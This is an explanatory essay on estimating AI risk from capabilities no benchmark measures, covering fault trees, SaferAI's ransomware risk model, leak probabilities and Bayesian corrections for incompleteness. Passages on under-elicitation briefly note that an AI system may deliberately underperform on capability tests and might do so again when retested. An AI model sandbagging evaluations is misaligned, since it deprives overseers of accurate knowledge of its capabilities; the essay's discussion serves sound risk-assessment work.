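# Estimating AI risk from dangerous capabilities that no test measures

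## How a risk model leaves out a capability that nothing measures

Quantitative AI risk modeling means estimating, in numbers, how likely an AI system is to cause or enable a given harm and how large that harm would be. The field is young and borrows most of its methods from nuclear power and other industries where accidents are rare but severe. Most of its data comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems.

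An AI system may have a dangerous capability that no benchmark tests. A risk model that relies on benchmark scores has no input for that capability, so the capability cannot raise the model's risk estimate. The *known risk* is the risk from the causes that a model lists, and the *total risk* is the risk from all causes, listed or not. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know the total risk, including the *unmeasured remainder*, which is the part that comes from capabilities no test tracks.

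*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) separates a hazard, which is a source of risk such as the ability to write malicious software, from the harm that may follow. It describes a risk model as laying out the causal steps from hazard to harm, then estimating how likely and severe each pathway is. Capability scores are inputs to such a model, but they are imperfect proxies because one benchmark often reflects several capabilities at once.

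### A small fault tree

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the chance of an accident by listing the event sequences that lead to it and combining their probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it to find which problems in a complex plant could matter most for public health and safety, according to its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. One of the main tools is the fault tree, which the NRC's *Fault tree* describes as a diagram that starts from a system failure and works backward to the equipment failures and operator errors that could produce it. Logic gates connect the events. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if any one of them does.

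The course *Risk-Informed Regulation for Technical Staff* draws a fault tree for a system that must deliver water from a tank through at least one of two pumps and at least one of three valves. The top event is "low pressure injection fails". Below it is an OR gate with three inputs, because the system fails if the tank, both pumps or all three valves fail. Both pumps can break down independently, which the tree shows as an AND gate, or a single cause can disable them both. The valves can fail in the same two ways.

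In an invented example, the tank fails once in 10,000 demands, and each pump and each valve fails independently once in 100. A shared cause disables both pumps once in 1,000 demands, and another disables all three valves once in 10,000. An AND gate multiplies independent probabilities, so both pumps fail independently once in 10,000 demands and all three valves once in a million. An OR gate combines independent probabilities as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is close to their sum when they are small. Adding the five probabilities gives about 13 system failures in 10,000 demands.

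Deleting the two boxes for shared causes lowers the answer to about 2 in 10,000, less than a sixth of what it was. The remaining numbers and the arithmetic are still right. The shorter tree is wrong only because it omits those two boxes, and a reader couldn't tell that from its output.

Analysts extend a fault tree down to the level where they have data on how often each part fails. Such data exist for pumps and valves, but there are very few for harm that AI systems enable, so modelers use expert judgment and benchmark scores instead.

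### Six steps, applied to one kind of ransomware attack

In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, published a detailed attempt to apply these methods to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized firm through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

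The modelers build scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack. The examples in the method paper alone yield 560 combinations, so the team keeps a few that have been common in the past, look realistic and leave room for AI to help. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this favors historically common attacks. They think the bias may be justified over 12 months, because wholly new scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk in so short a time. They offer no data for this judgment about how much risk the model omits.

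The method models each scenario as the product of four quantities: the number of attacking groups, the attempts each group makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It breaks the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of 14 tactics that attackers use. The ransomware model keeps 11 of these tactics and combines them with an AND gate, so the attackers must succeed at all 11. The method also provides an OR gate for cases where either of two techniques would be enough.

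The team estimated a baseline without AI from crime statistics, industry surveys and expert review: 10 groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Multiplying these gives roughly $102 million in damage a year.

An *indicator* is a measurement of an AI system, usually a benchmark score, that a risk model takes as input. Murray and colleagues require a benchmark to be unsaturated, accepted by researchers as a meaningful measure, and made up of tasks relevant to the risk. A benchmark is unsaturated if the best AI systems still score well below the maximum. The team judges acceptance by citations and by the benchmark's presence on influential leaderboards. For convenience, they also require that scoring not depend on another AI system and that tasks be realistic, self-contained, and possible to rank by difficulty.

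The team examined 24 benchmarks for the cyber models and used two. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The table shows how the ransomware model uses these benchmarks.

| Quantity in the model | Baseline | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | BountyBench |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | BountyBench |
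| Breaking in | 60% | BountyBench |
| Running malicious code | 50% | BountyBench |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | BountyBench |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | Cybench |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | Cybench |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | Cybench |
| Average ransom, if paid | $550,000 | Cybench |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | Cybench |
| Scanning for targets; preparing tools | 100% each | none |
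| Exploring the network; sending data out | 85% each | none |
| Collecting data; controlling the attack remotely | 90% each | none |

Each selection rule has a sensible purpose but narrows what the model can represent. The team drops a benchmark that every leading system passes because it cannot distinguish between them, even though a capability that all of them have may be the one attackers use most. Citations take time to build up, which puts tests of new capabilities at a disadvantage. The team judges relevance against steps already in the scenario, so a test of something no step mentions cannot qualify. The rule on scoring tends to exclude skills such as persuasion, which have no answer key and need somebody to judge the result. Murray and colleagues list the lack of benchmarks for social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access or money, among the limitations of the cyber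 models.

**Mapping scores to probabilities.** This step uses *elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts. The experts consider one benchmark task at a time. They assume it is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten, and estimate how likely the group is to succeed at a given step with the system's help. For the ransomware model, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each expert had 50 estimates to make per round, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, each with a range and a rationale. To limit the work, the team didn't ask for an AI estimate where the baseline probability was already 85% or higher, which explains the last three rows of the table.

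To combine the experts' estimates, a computer draws values at random from their ranges many thousands of times and passes them through a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Such a network can include a *leak probability*, the chance that an event occurs when none of its listed causes does, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. The calculation produces a distribution of yearly damage. When the team used language models in place of the experts, the range for attackers using the best AI of late 2025 was about $9 million to about $1.7 billion, excluding the top and bottom 5%. The team presents all these figures as illustrations and advises against basing decisions on them.

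### Where the capability drops out

After the six steps, the estimate depends only on the AI system's scores on Cybench and BountyBench. If R is the yearly damage and B₁ and B₂ are the scores, then R = f(B₁, B₂). Two systems with the same two scores get the same estimate, whatever else they can do.

Suppose one of the two is a gifted negotiator that reads a frightened manager's messages well, sets a deadline the manager believes and doubles the share of victims who pay, from 30% to 60%. At the baseline of 128 successful attacks a year and an average ransom of $550,000, this adds about $21 million in damage a year. The risk model's output includes none of it, because the model uses Cybench scores to estimate success in negotiation, and Cybench has no negotiation tasks. Murray and colleagues concede that neither benchmark suits this step. They chose Cybench because its cryptography tasks give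 some indication of the quality of the encryption, which may affect the bargaining. The simulated experts' most likely value for the chance of payment nevertheless fell from 34% with the AI of late 2025 to 30% with an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

The 85% rule has a similar effect. Each step it exempts has little room to improve, but if AI made success certain at all four exempt steps that can fail, the overall chance of success would rise from 6.4% to nearly 11% and the yearly damage from about $102 million to about $175 million, while the model's estimates would stay the same.

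The experts reduce the problem somewhat, because their instructions encourage them to consider what else an AI system could probably do if it could solve a given task. Their answers may therefore reflect skills that the task does not test. But the experts cannot distinguish between two systems that solve the same tasks and differ in everything else.

### Poor proxies, named gaps and unconceived capabilities

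The indicator for ransom negotiation is a *poor proxy*. The model includes the step and connects it to a score, but the score is a weak measure of negotiating skill. The remedy is a better test or, if none is available, a wider range around the estimate.

A *named gap* is a capability that analysts can describe but have no indicator for. Hands-on laboratory skill is an example that matters for biological weapons. Growing a virus takes *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up through practice and cannot fully put into words, such as what a healthy cell culture looks like or what to try when a protocol fails for no visible reason. A written test can establish that an AI system knows the protocol. Whether a beginner who consults the system at the bench would get the experiment to work is another matter. (A modeler who uses the written test as the indicator anyway has turned the named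 gap into a poor proxy.)

Researchers can measure this with an uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues rate uplift studies, and expert attempts to draw harmful behavior out of a system, as more comprehensive than benchmarks. They left both out because of their cost and because the results apply to one AI system and soon go out of date. Some uplift studies are hardly possible. For example, nobody can run a realistic one on a state's intelligence service attacking an espionage target.

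A modeler can give a named gap its own node even without a measurement. In the biological case, the node might read "the AI supplies the practical guidance that a beginner lacks", with a probability from experts and a wide range. The estimate would be uncertain, but the calculation would include it. Murray and colleagues suggest something similar for the possibility that tests understate what AI systems can do, either because the testers made too little effort or because a system deliberately underperforms. They expect that such a node would outweigh every other parameter because it would affect all the scenarios at once, like the shared cause that disables both pumps.

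Even after modelers add the node, its value can still be hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues consider amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, which they assume does not happen now. The baseline is therefore zero attackers and zero attempts, and multiplying zero by any factor for AI assistance still gives zero. Someone has to choose an absolute figure without historical data to base it on.

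An *unconceived capability* is one that nobody has yet described, so no list includes it. Any example we can give is therefore a former one, such as coordination among many AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). A modeler who pictured AI as one assistant helping one criminal would have drawn no node for several hundred agents that divide up an attack and share their discoveries. Even a perfect score on Cybench would not have revealed the omission, because Cybench tests what a system can do with one puzzle at a time. Once somebody describes the possibility, it becomes a named gap, and the modeler can add it to the tree. Whether a capability counts as unconceived therefore depends on the date and on the group of analysts, since one team may be familiar with a capability that another has never considered.

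Murray and colleagues call a completely novel AI threat an "unknown unknown" and say that modeling it would take a different approach from theirs. Nobody can draw a node for such a threat, so it can enter the calculation only through a *catch-all term*, meaning any quantity that stands for every cause not listed separately. Only unconceived capabilities strictly need a catch-all term, but in practice it would also have to cover many named gaps. Each new node adds to a process that already takes highly skilled experts weeks or months for a single scenario, so a team will leave many of those gaps without nodes.

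### Three kinds of uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has terms for these problems. Its guidance on uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment, last revised in 2017, distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, all of which come from a lack of knowledge rather than chance.

*Parameter uncertainty* is about the values of the quantities in a model. SaferAI's best estimate for the number of ransomware groups of this kind is 10, with a range from 1 to 40. *Model uncertainty* is about how the model represents the world. SaferAI's network treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more attackers. Poor proxies mostly add model uncertainty, because they put the link between the score and the step in doubt.

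*Completeness uncertainty* comes from what the model leaves out, knowingly or not. In an earlier draft of the NRC's guidance, the term covers both phenomena that nobody has recognized and factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for handling. These roughly correspond to unconceived capabilities and named gaps.

The three kinds of uncertainty differ in how visible they are. Parameter uncertainty appears as a spread in the model's output, and analysts can explore model uncertainty by building the model another way and comparing the results. Completeness uncertainty doesn't show in the output. The range from $9 million to $1.7 billion is very wide because the quantities on the list are uncertain, and it would be just as wide if the list were missing half the ways AI could help the attackers.

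Analysts disagree about how to account for the risk from unmeasured capabilities. One proposal is to add a separate term to the model and ask experts to estimate its value. Another is to multiply the known risk by a factor based on past experience, and a third is to infer the untested capabilities from the tested ones. Some writers argue that the evidence doesn't support a single probability and that analysts should report a range to reflect their ignorance. Others would rely on safety margins, as engineers often do, without putting a number on the unmeasured risk. The disagreement largely depends on three questions: whether experts can judge what is missing from a list, whether past AI surprises provide a usable base rate, and whether estimating the unmeasured risk leads to better decisions.

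## Adding a term for unknown causes to the model

The most direct way to account for unmeasured risk is to add a term for it to the model. A model that combines only listed causes gives the same answer as one with an extra term for "everything else" whose probability is zero. An analyst who reports that answer as the total risk is therefore assuming that unlisted causes add no risk. Everett and Dezfuli (2018) call this "the most optimistic assumption possible" in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which NASA's safety office sponsored.

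Analysts can leave out the term for unknown causes if they present their result as the known risk only. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts whose discussion suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. A lower bound can be enough to compare two safeguards or find the most important pathway. It is much less useful for checking a system against a risk limit, because the true risk may be above the limit while the bound is below it. Murray and colleagues say that decision-makers would ideally have a total to compare with the risk they are willing to tolerate, but that their own study gave up breadth to model each scenario in credible detail.

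### The leak probability in an OR gate

The simplest catch-all term is the leak probability, which is the probability that an effect occurs when none of its listed causes is present. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, a paper from 1988, describes it in a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. Henrion reasons that no such network is ever complete, so it helps to ask the expert for this probability.

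Suppose an attack can succeed by any of several routes, and route j works with probability pⱼ, independently of the others. The attack fails only if every route fails, which has probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The leak acts as one more route that is always open and works with probability p₀. The attack must now fail by that route too, so the chance of failure shrinks by a factor of (1 − p₀). The chance of success is whatever remains:

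P = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If the three listed routes have success chances of 2%, 3% and 1%, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.941, so the attack has a 5.9% chance of success. Adding a 5% leak for a route that nobody has described multiplies 0.941 by 0.95, which gives 0.894. The chance of success rises to 10.6%, and nearly half of that comes from the leak.

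An expert who estimates the chance of success when only the first route is open may already be allowing for tricks that are not on the list. With a background of 5%, that expert would answer 6.9% instead of 2%, and the answers for the other two routes would be about 7.9% and 6%. Entering these three figures together with a 5% leak counts the background four times and gives 23%. Henrion corrects this by dividing each factor (1 − pⱼ) by (1 − p₀) before multiplying, which brings the result back to 10.6%. Adding a leak to Murray and colleagues' models could cause the same double counting, because their experts' answers may already include some skills that the benchmarks do not test.

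A leak can also cover causes that the modeler knows about but leaves out to keep the model small. Pradhan, Provan and colleagues built a network of 448 nodes for diseases of the liver and bile ducts, described in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013), with a leak for every node that has a listed cause. When a user extracts a small part of the network to work on, the software moves the probability of the deleted diseases into the leaks, so that the totals stay the same. In the attack example, deleting the 3% route would raise the leak from 5% to 7.85% and leave the answer at 10.6%.

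A team with no time to model a named gap could likewise make a rough estimate and add it to the leak. It cannot do this for a capability it has not thought of. Henrion's expert, who had advised orchard owners for ten years, estimated a 10% chance of late growth in a tree with none of the three listed causes. That kind of experience is a reasonable basis for a leak, but no analyst has comparable experience with AI systems that do not exist yet.

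Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that it would normally account for missing pathways and do not claim to have found every path to success. In their ransomware model, a 5% leak would raise the chance of success without AI from 6.4% to about 11% and the yearly damage from roughly $102 million to $177 million. There is no evidence for either value, yet the choice between them matters more than many of the estimates that took the experts weeks.

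### An unmeasured capability inside a chain of steps

A leak in an OR gate represents a separate route to the same harm. Many AI capabilities would instead make an existing step easier, as the gifted ransom negotiator does, so they need a different calculation.

If an attack has three steps that succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and all three must succeed, the attack works 1% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that the AI system has an unmeasured capability that makes the last step certain, that step succeeds with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.19, or 1.9%, which is almost double the original estimate.

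The effect depends heavily on which step the capability helps. If it made the first step certain instead, the same 10% chance would raise the total only to 1.1%. If it made the second step certain, the total would rise only to 1.4%. An unmeasured capability adds the most risk at the step where attackers now fail most often, because that step has the most room to improve. Modelers can therefore identify where such a capability would matter most without knowing what it might be.

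*Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) gives the general form of this calculation. In a *noisy AND gate*, a condition that does not hold still counts as met with some fixed probability. The last step above is an example. It fails 90% of the time, and one time in ten the unmeasured capability makes up for the failure.

The gate also has a leaky version, in which the leak lowers the probability of the outcome instead of raising it. This leak is the chance that the outcome does not occur even though every listed condition holds, for example because the modeler overlooked a requirement. If the three-step attack also needs a reliable way to launder the proceeds, and only half of the groups have one, the true figure is 0.5% instead of 1%.

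Leaving routes to harm or capabilities out of a risk model makes its estimate too low, while leaving out obstacles makes it too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether current tests of chemical and biological capabilities under- or overestimate the risk, partly because they usually assess one tool at a time, while a real project might use several. A catch-all term that can only add probability assumes that the risk is underestimated. That assumption is easier to defend for missing capabilities than for a risk model as a whole, because an attacker who gains an extra capability can always choose not to use it.

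### Working back from the total

To use a leak term, someone chooses p₀ and then calculates the total probability of failure. Everett and Dezfuli instead start by estimating how likely the system is to fail for any reason, then calculate how much of that probability the listed causes leave unexplained.

They add a box called "unknown causes" to the fault tree and connect it to the system failure through an OR gate. The box is an *undeveloped event*, which means that analysts do not break it down any further. Let P_K be the probability of failure from known causes, P_U the probability of failure from unknown causes and P_T the total. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the OR gate gives

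P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U

The last term prevents double counting of cases in which both kinds of failure occur. Solving for the unknown part gives

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If the fault tree yields 10% (P_K) and engineers believe that the total is 30% (P_T), then P_U is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%. The formula makes sense only if P_T is at least as large as P_K. Because the two figures come from different sources, P_K may exceed P_T, which would mean that the analysts' assumptions contradict each other.

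None of these probabilities is known exactly, so Everett and Dezfuli replace each with a distribution. In their example, the known risk has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the total risk has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. A simulation with 10,000 trials gives the risk from unknown causes a mean of 23% and a standard deviation of 7 points.

The 30% is what engineers believe before they see the fault tree, and seeing it should affect that belief. Everett and Dezfuli therefore treat the fault tree's result as evidence about the total and apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The revised probability of each possible total is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability that the analysts would get their result if that total were correct.

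To calculate the likelihood, Everett and Dezfuli need to know how much of the total risk a fault tree analysis usually finds. They call this share the completeness factor, C = P_K / P_T, and give it a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the factor is 0.3, a total risk of 30% should produce a fault tree result of about 9%, close to the 10% that the analysts found. Totals of 60% and 10% should produce results of 18% and 3%, which are further from 10%, so those totals become less probable. In Everett and Dezfuli's conference slides, the revised total has a mean of 32% and a standard deviation of about 8 points.

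| Quantity in the example | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Known risk, from the fault tree | 10% | 5 points |
| Total risk, before the fault tree | 30% | 10 points |
| Completeness factor | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total risk, after the fault tree | 32% | 8 points |

The slides also show that if the limit on acceptable risk falls between the two estimates, the fault tree alone indicates with high confidence that the system is safe enough, while the revised total indicates that it probably isn't.

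The result depends mostly on the completeness factor. Everett and Dezfuli do not vary it in their example, but repeating their calculation with a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.3, and the same standard deviation, lowers the revised total from 32% to about 14%. The fault tree and the initial estimate are unchanged. They describe 0.3 as roughly consistent with NASA guidance for new systems developed under time pressure, such as the Space Shuttle. AI modelers have no such guidance. Murray and colleagues could defend either 0.3 or 0.8 as the share of ransomware risk that their scenario steps and two benchmarks capture, and the choice would change the total by more than a factor of two.

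The method accounts for a long run of successful operation better than an ordinary fault tree does. Such a record makes large unknown causes less likely, which lowers P_U, but it hardly changes the estimates for well-studied parts. The same would hold for an AI system that people had used widely for years without serious harm. But developers now replace their systems so quickly that few build up such a record, and a successor may have capabilities that its predecessor lacked.

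### Whether unknown causes are independent of known ones

Everett and Dezfuli make two separate assumptions about how known and unknown causes are related. The first, which the formula for P_U requires, is that a failure from a known cause makes a failure from an unknown cause neither more nor less likely. They argue that engineers have investigated the known causes well enough to understand their implications, so any remaining causes are probably unrelated to them.

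An error in the formula's independence assumption has a limited effect here. With a total risk of 30% and a known risk of 10%, independence gives a P_U of 22%. P_U would be 20% if the two kinds of failure never occurred together and 30% if every known failure coincided with an unknown one, and no other form of dependence would put it outside that range.

The second assumption is about whether analysts should raise their estimate of P_U if P_K turns out to be higher than they thought. Everett and Dezfuli see arguments both ways. Unknown causes are by definition unlike the listed ones, which suggests that the two estimates are independent. But a poorly run safety program would make both kinds of failure more common, which suggests that the estimates are correlated. The published example assumes complete correlation, largely because this simplifies the mathematics. If the estimates are independent,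 the analyst has to find the distribution that, combined with the known risk, reproduces the total, and Everett and Dezfuli leave that problem out of the paper.

The mean and standard deviation are easy to calculate without solving the full problem. Assuming independence rather than complete correlation hardly affects the central estimate and moderately affects its uncertainty. In the example, the unknown causes have a mean of about 22% and a standard deviation of 10 points under independence, compared with 23% and 7 points under complete correlation.

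Correlation is the more plausible assumption for AI systems. Jackson and colleagues point out that capabilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, a system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. A system that scores unusually well on the listed capabilities is therefore more likely to have strong unlisted ones. A leak fixed at 5% for all systems doesn't account for this, and its error will be largest for the most capable systems, which are the ones developers worry about.

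### Where an estimate of the total comes from

The method requires an estimate of the total risk that does not come from the fault tree. Everett and Dezfuli consider this a mild requirement because most engineered systems evolve from earlier ones, so engineers usually have a reasonable idea of how often a new one will fail. In their example, the best past rocket launchers failed about once in 200 flights, so a new design is unlikely to fail less often than once in 500.

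Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, agrees that the failure probability of a whole rocket is easier to judge than that of its parts. A range of 1% to 10% per mission is easy to defend for a typical medium or heavy launcher certified by the US government, but it is much harder to give a range for a single valve under the vibration and heat of a launch. For nuclear plants, the parts are easier to judge than the whole, because most of the data concern individual components.

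AI risk has neither advantage, because there is little data on the steps and no family of earlier systems whose overall record would give a range for the total. History does provide a limit in some cases. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological weapon attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. But the bound applies to a world with the AI systems of those years, and the aim is to estimate how much risk a new system adds.

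Everett and Dezfuli anticipate the difficulty and argue that someone with no belief about the total has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. This seems wrong. The team that modeled ransomware knew that its benchmarks did not test negotiation, so it could be quite sure that its list of causes was incomplete without knowing whether the total was twice the known risk or ten times.

Their other suggestion is to start with a non-informative prior, an initial distribution meant to express ignorance, and update it with whatever evidence is available. Guarro's paper shows why choosing such a prior is difficult. Suppose a system fails if either of two components fails, and an analyst who knows nothing treats every failure probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Applying this assumption to each component gives each an average of 50%, which implies an average of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, for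 the system. Applying it directly to the system gives an average of 50%, so two priors that are both meant to express complete ignorance contradict each other.

Data reduce the disagreement but do not remove it. In Guarro's example, the first component fails once in ten tests and the second never fails. The system's average failure probability is then about 24% if we start from ignorance about the components, and about 17% if we start from ignorance about the system. The starting points move further apart with more components. Ten components in such a chain, each with an average failure probability of 50%, imply a system that fails 99.9% of the time. A detailed AI risk model may have dozens of steps, perhaps with no data on some of them, so if we started from ignorance, the answer would be determined by the number of steps in the model.

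Without close relatives for comparison, then, the estimate of the total has to come from expert judgment about AI risk in general. The method can still check that this judgment is consistent with the model and with what the experts believe about the model's completeness. It cannot supply the judgment, and if the experts formed their view of the total by reading risk models, the calculation uses the same evidence twice. (Whether experts are any good at such judgments, and whether a single probability for the unknown even has a meaning, are disputed.)

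### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Both approaches so far place the remainder in a box inside the model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, place it outside. They observe that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

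The vertical bar means "given". An analysis provides only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. To get P(X), the reader also has to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed and how large the risk would be in that case.

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes a term of one in a million to the overall risk. The total is slightly more than that, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from this term.

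"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes flaws in a risk estimate's theory, model and calculation. Omitting a cause is mainly a flaw in the model. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which greatly increased the yield. An AI risk model that omits a dangerous capability could fail in the same way, giving an estimate that is far too low even if everything in the calculation is right.

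The correction matters most when the estimate is very small. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of an AI-enabled biological attack with mass casualties at 1 in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance that the tests missed a decisive capability, and the yearly risk would then be 1 in 100, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 920, which is about eleven times the model's figure. For ransomware, where 6.4% of attempts succeed, a 10% chance that the true rate is double raises the estimate only to about 7%. These figures are invented, but in general a crude allowance for omissions is good enough for modeling common crimes, while for rare catastrophes the allowance may make up almost the entire estimate.

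One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that an extremely low estimate has hardly any room to fall, so nearly every correction raises it. This reply applies to the biological example but not to ransomware. It also partly answers the worry about overlooked obstacles, because when an estimate is already close to zero, a missing obstacle can lower it only slightly, while a missing capability can multiply it many times.

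Applying the formula to AI requires a careful definition of "sound". Ord and colleagues take one in a thousand as a plausible rate of serious error, based partly on how often scientific journals would retract papers if all of them were closely scrutinized. AI risk models, by contrast, are openly described by their makers as incomplete. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If "sound" meant "complete", the chance of a flaw would be close to 100%. It is more useful to call a model sound if its omissions are too small to matter for the decision. Ord and colleagues likewise ask that theories and models be adequate for the purpose, even if they are not strictly correct.

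The remaining input, the risk if the analysis is flawed, is even harder to estimate. Discussing whether a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, Ord and colleagues write that few would dispute that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. They use the formula mainly to show how small both unknown numbers would have to be for the risk to be acceptable, and then ask whether anyone has given a reason to believe they are that small. This doesn't require a precise estimate of the remainder. In the biological example, a developer that wants a total risk below 1 in 5,000 has to show that the product of the two unknown numbers is below roughly 1 in 10,000. If the chance of a decisive omission is 10%, the risk given such an omission would have to be below about 1 in 1,000.

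Independent arguments can reduce the chance of a flaw, because all of them would have to fail together. Jackson and colleagues propose something similar for AI: build several models with different assumptions, average their results, and be more confident where the results agree. Agreement justifies less extra confidence than it appears to if the models share inputs. Ten models that all rely on the same benchmarks will produce similar results for a capability that none of those benchmarks tests, and that agreement is not evidence that the capability is absent.

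### A shared cause of underestimates

Even a capability that has its own test can go unmeasured, because testers may fail to draw out everything a system can do. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, a term unrelated to eliciting estimates from experts. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research observed that models that fail a task without tools or supporting software often succeed once testers provide a better setup. A low score may therefore reflect the test conditions as much as the system's abilities.

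Murray and colleagues expect a node for under-elicitation to outweigh every other parameter, and the structure of the ransomware model helps explain why. Five of the steps that determine whether an attempt succeeds depend on benchmark scores, and the model multiplies their probabilities. If the true probability at each of these steps is a tenth higher than estimated, the chance of success rises by 61%, from 6.4% to about 10.3%. If the number of groups and the number of attempts are also a tenth higher than estimated, the yearly damage almost doubles.

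If the tests miss some of an AI's ability, the error would affect all nine of Murray and colleagues' cyber models, because they depend on the same two benchmarks. Suppose the nine scenarios are equally large, and each has a 20% chance that testers have missed enough ability to double the damage. The expected total rises by 20% whether the errors are independent or shared. If they are independent, accurate estimates in some scenarios offset mistakes in others, and the chance that the damage doubles in all nine is about one in two million, compared with 20% if the errors have one shared cause.

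The expected risk also changes when steps in a single chain share an unknown cause. Suppose each step in the three-step attack, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, has a separate 10% chance that an unmeasured capability makes it certain. The steps then succeed with probabilities of 0.55, 0.28 and 0.19, and the attack succeeds with probability 2.9%. If there is instead a single 10% chance of a general ability that makes all three steps certain, the attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%. That is almost four times as high, even though each step is exactly as likely to succeed as before.

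A modeler who adds a separate leak to every gate will still underestimate the risk if the missing capabilities occur together. A parent node, a single box on which all the affected steps depend, corrects this. It also requires fewer estimates than modeling each correlation separately. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that estimating all those relationships could introduce more uncertainty than it removes. A parent node for under-elicitation needs only a probability that testers have missed something and an estimate of how much each step would change if they had.

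Testers can measure the probability that an assessment misses a capability it tested for, unlike the leak for a capability no one has thought of. They can take a system they assessed a year ago, give it better tools and more attempts, and record how often it now passes tasks it had failed. Repeating this for many systems would give the rate at which first assessments underestimate what a system can do. The rate would apply only to capabilities for which a test exists, and a system that deliberately underperforms might do so again when retested.

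## Scaling up the known risk from the record of past surprises

Analysts can also estimate the risk from unknown causes without imagining what those causes might be. They take earlier programs that ran long enough for most of the surprises to appear, compare the total risk with what people could have calculated at the start, and scale up a new system's known risk by the same ratio. They don't have to judge how complete a list of causes is, but they do have to decide which past programs the new system resembles.

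Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) calculated such ratios from about 60 years of records in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a study funded by NASA. They counted both unknown causes and underappreciated ones, whose importance engineers had not fully understood. Both Space Shuttle losses had underappreciated causes. On Challenger in 1986, hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster rocket and ruptured the external fuel tank. On Columbia in 2003, foam insulation from the tank punctured the wing, which let in hot gas during reentry. Testing subsystems separately tends to miss such interactions, and flying the whole vehicle often enough to find them costs too much.

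### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

Two accidents are too few to show how the Shuttle's risk changed over the years, so Benjamin and colleagues compared calculations instead. They took the total risk from a 2011 study by Hamlin and colleagues, which applied a full-scope risk model of the Shuttle to each past launch. Analysts had built the model after both accidents, so it included what they had learned from the accidents. The model gives a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight.

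Benjamin estimated the known risk as if neither accident had happened, by changing the model's probabilities for two scenarios, debris strikes during ascent and catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, to their much lower present-day values. This lowers the estimated risk for the first flight to 1 in 42.

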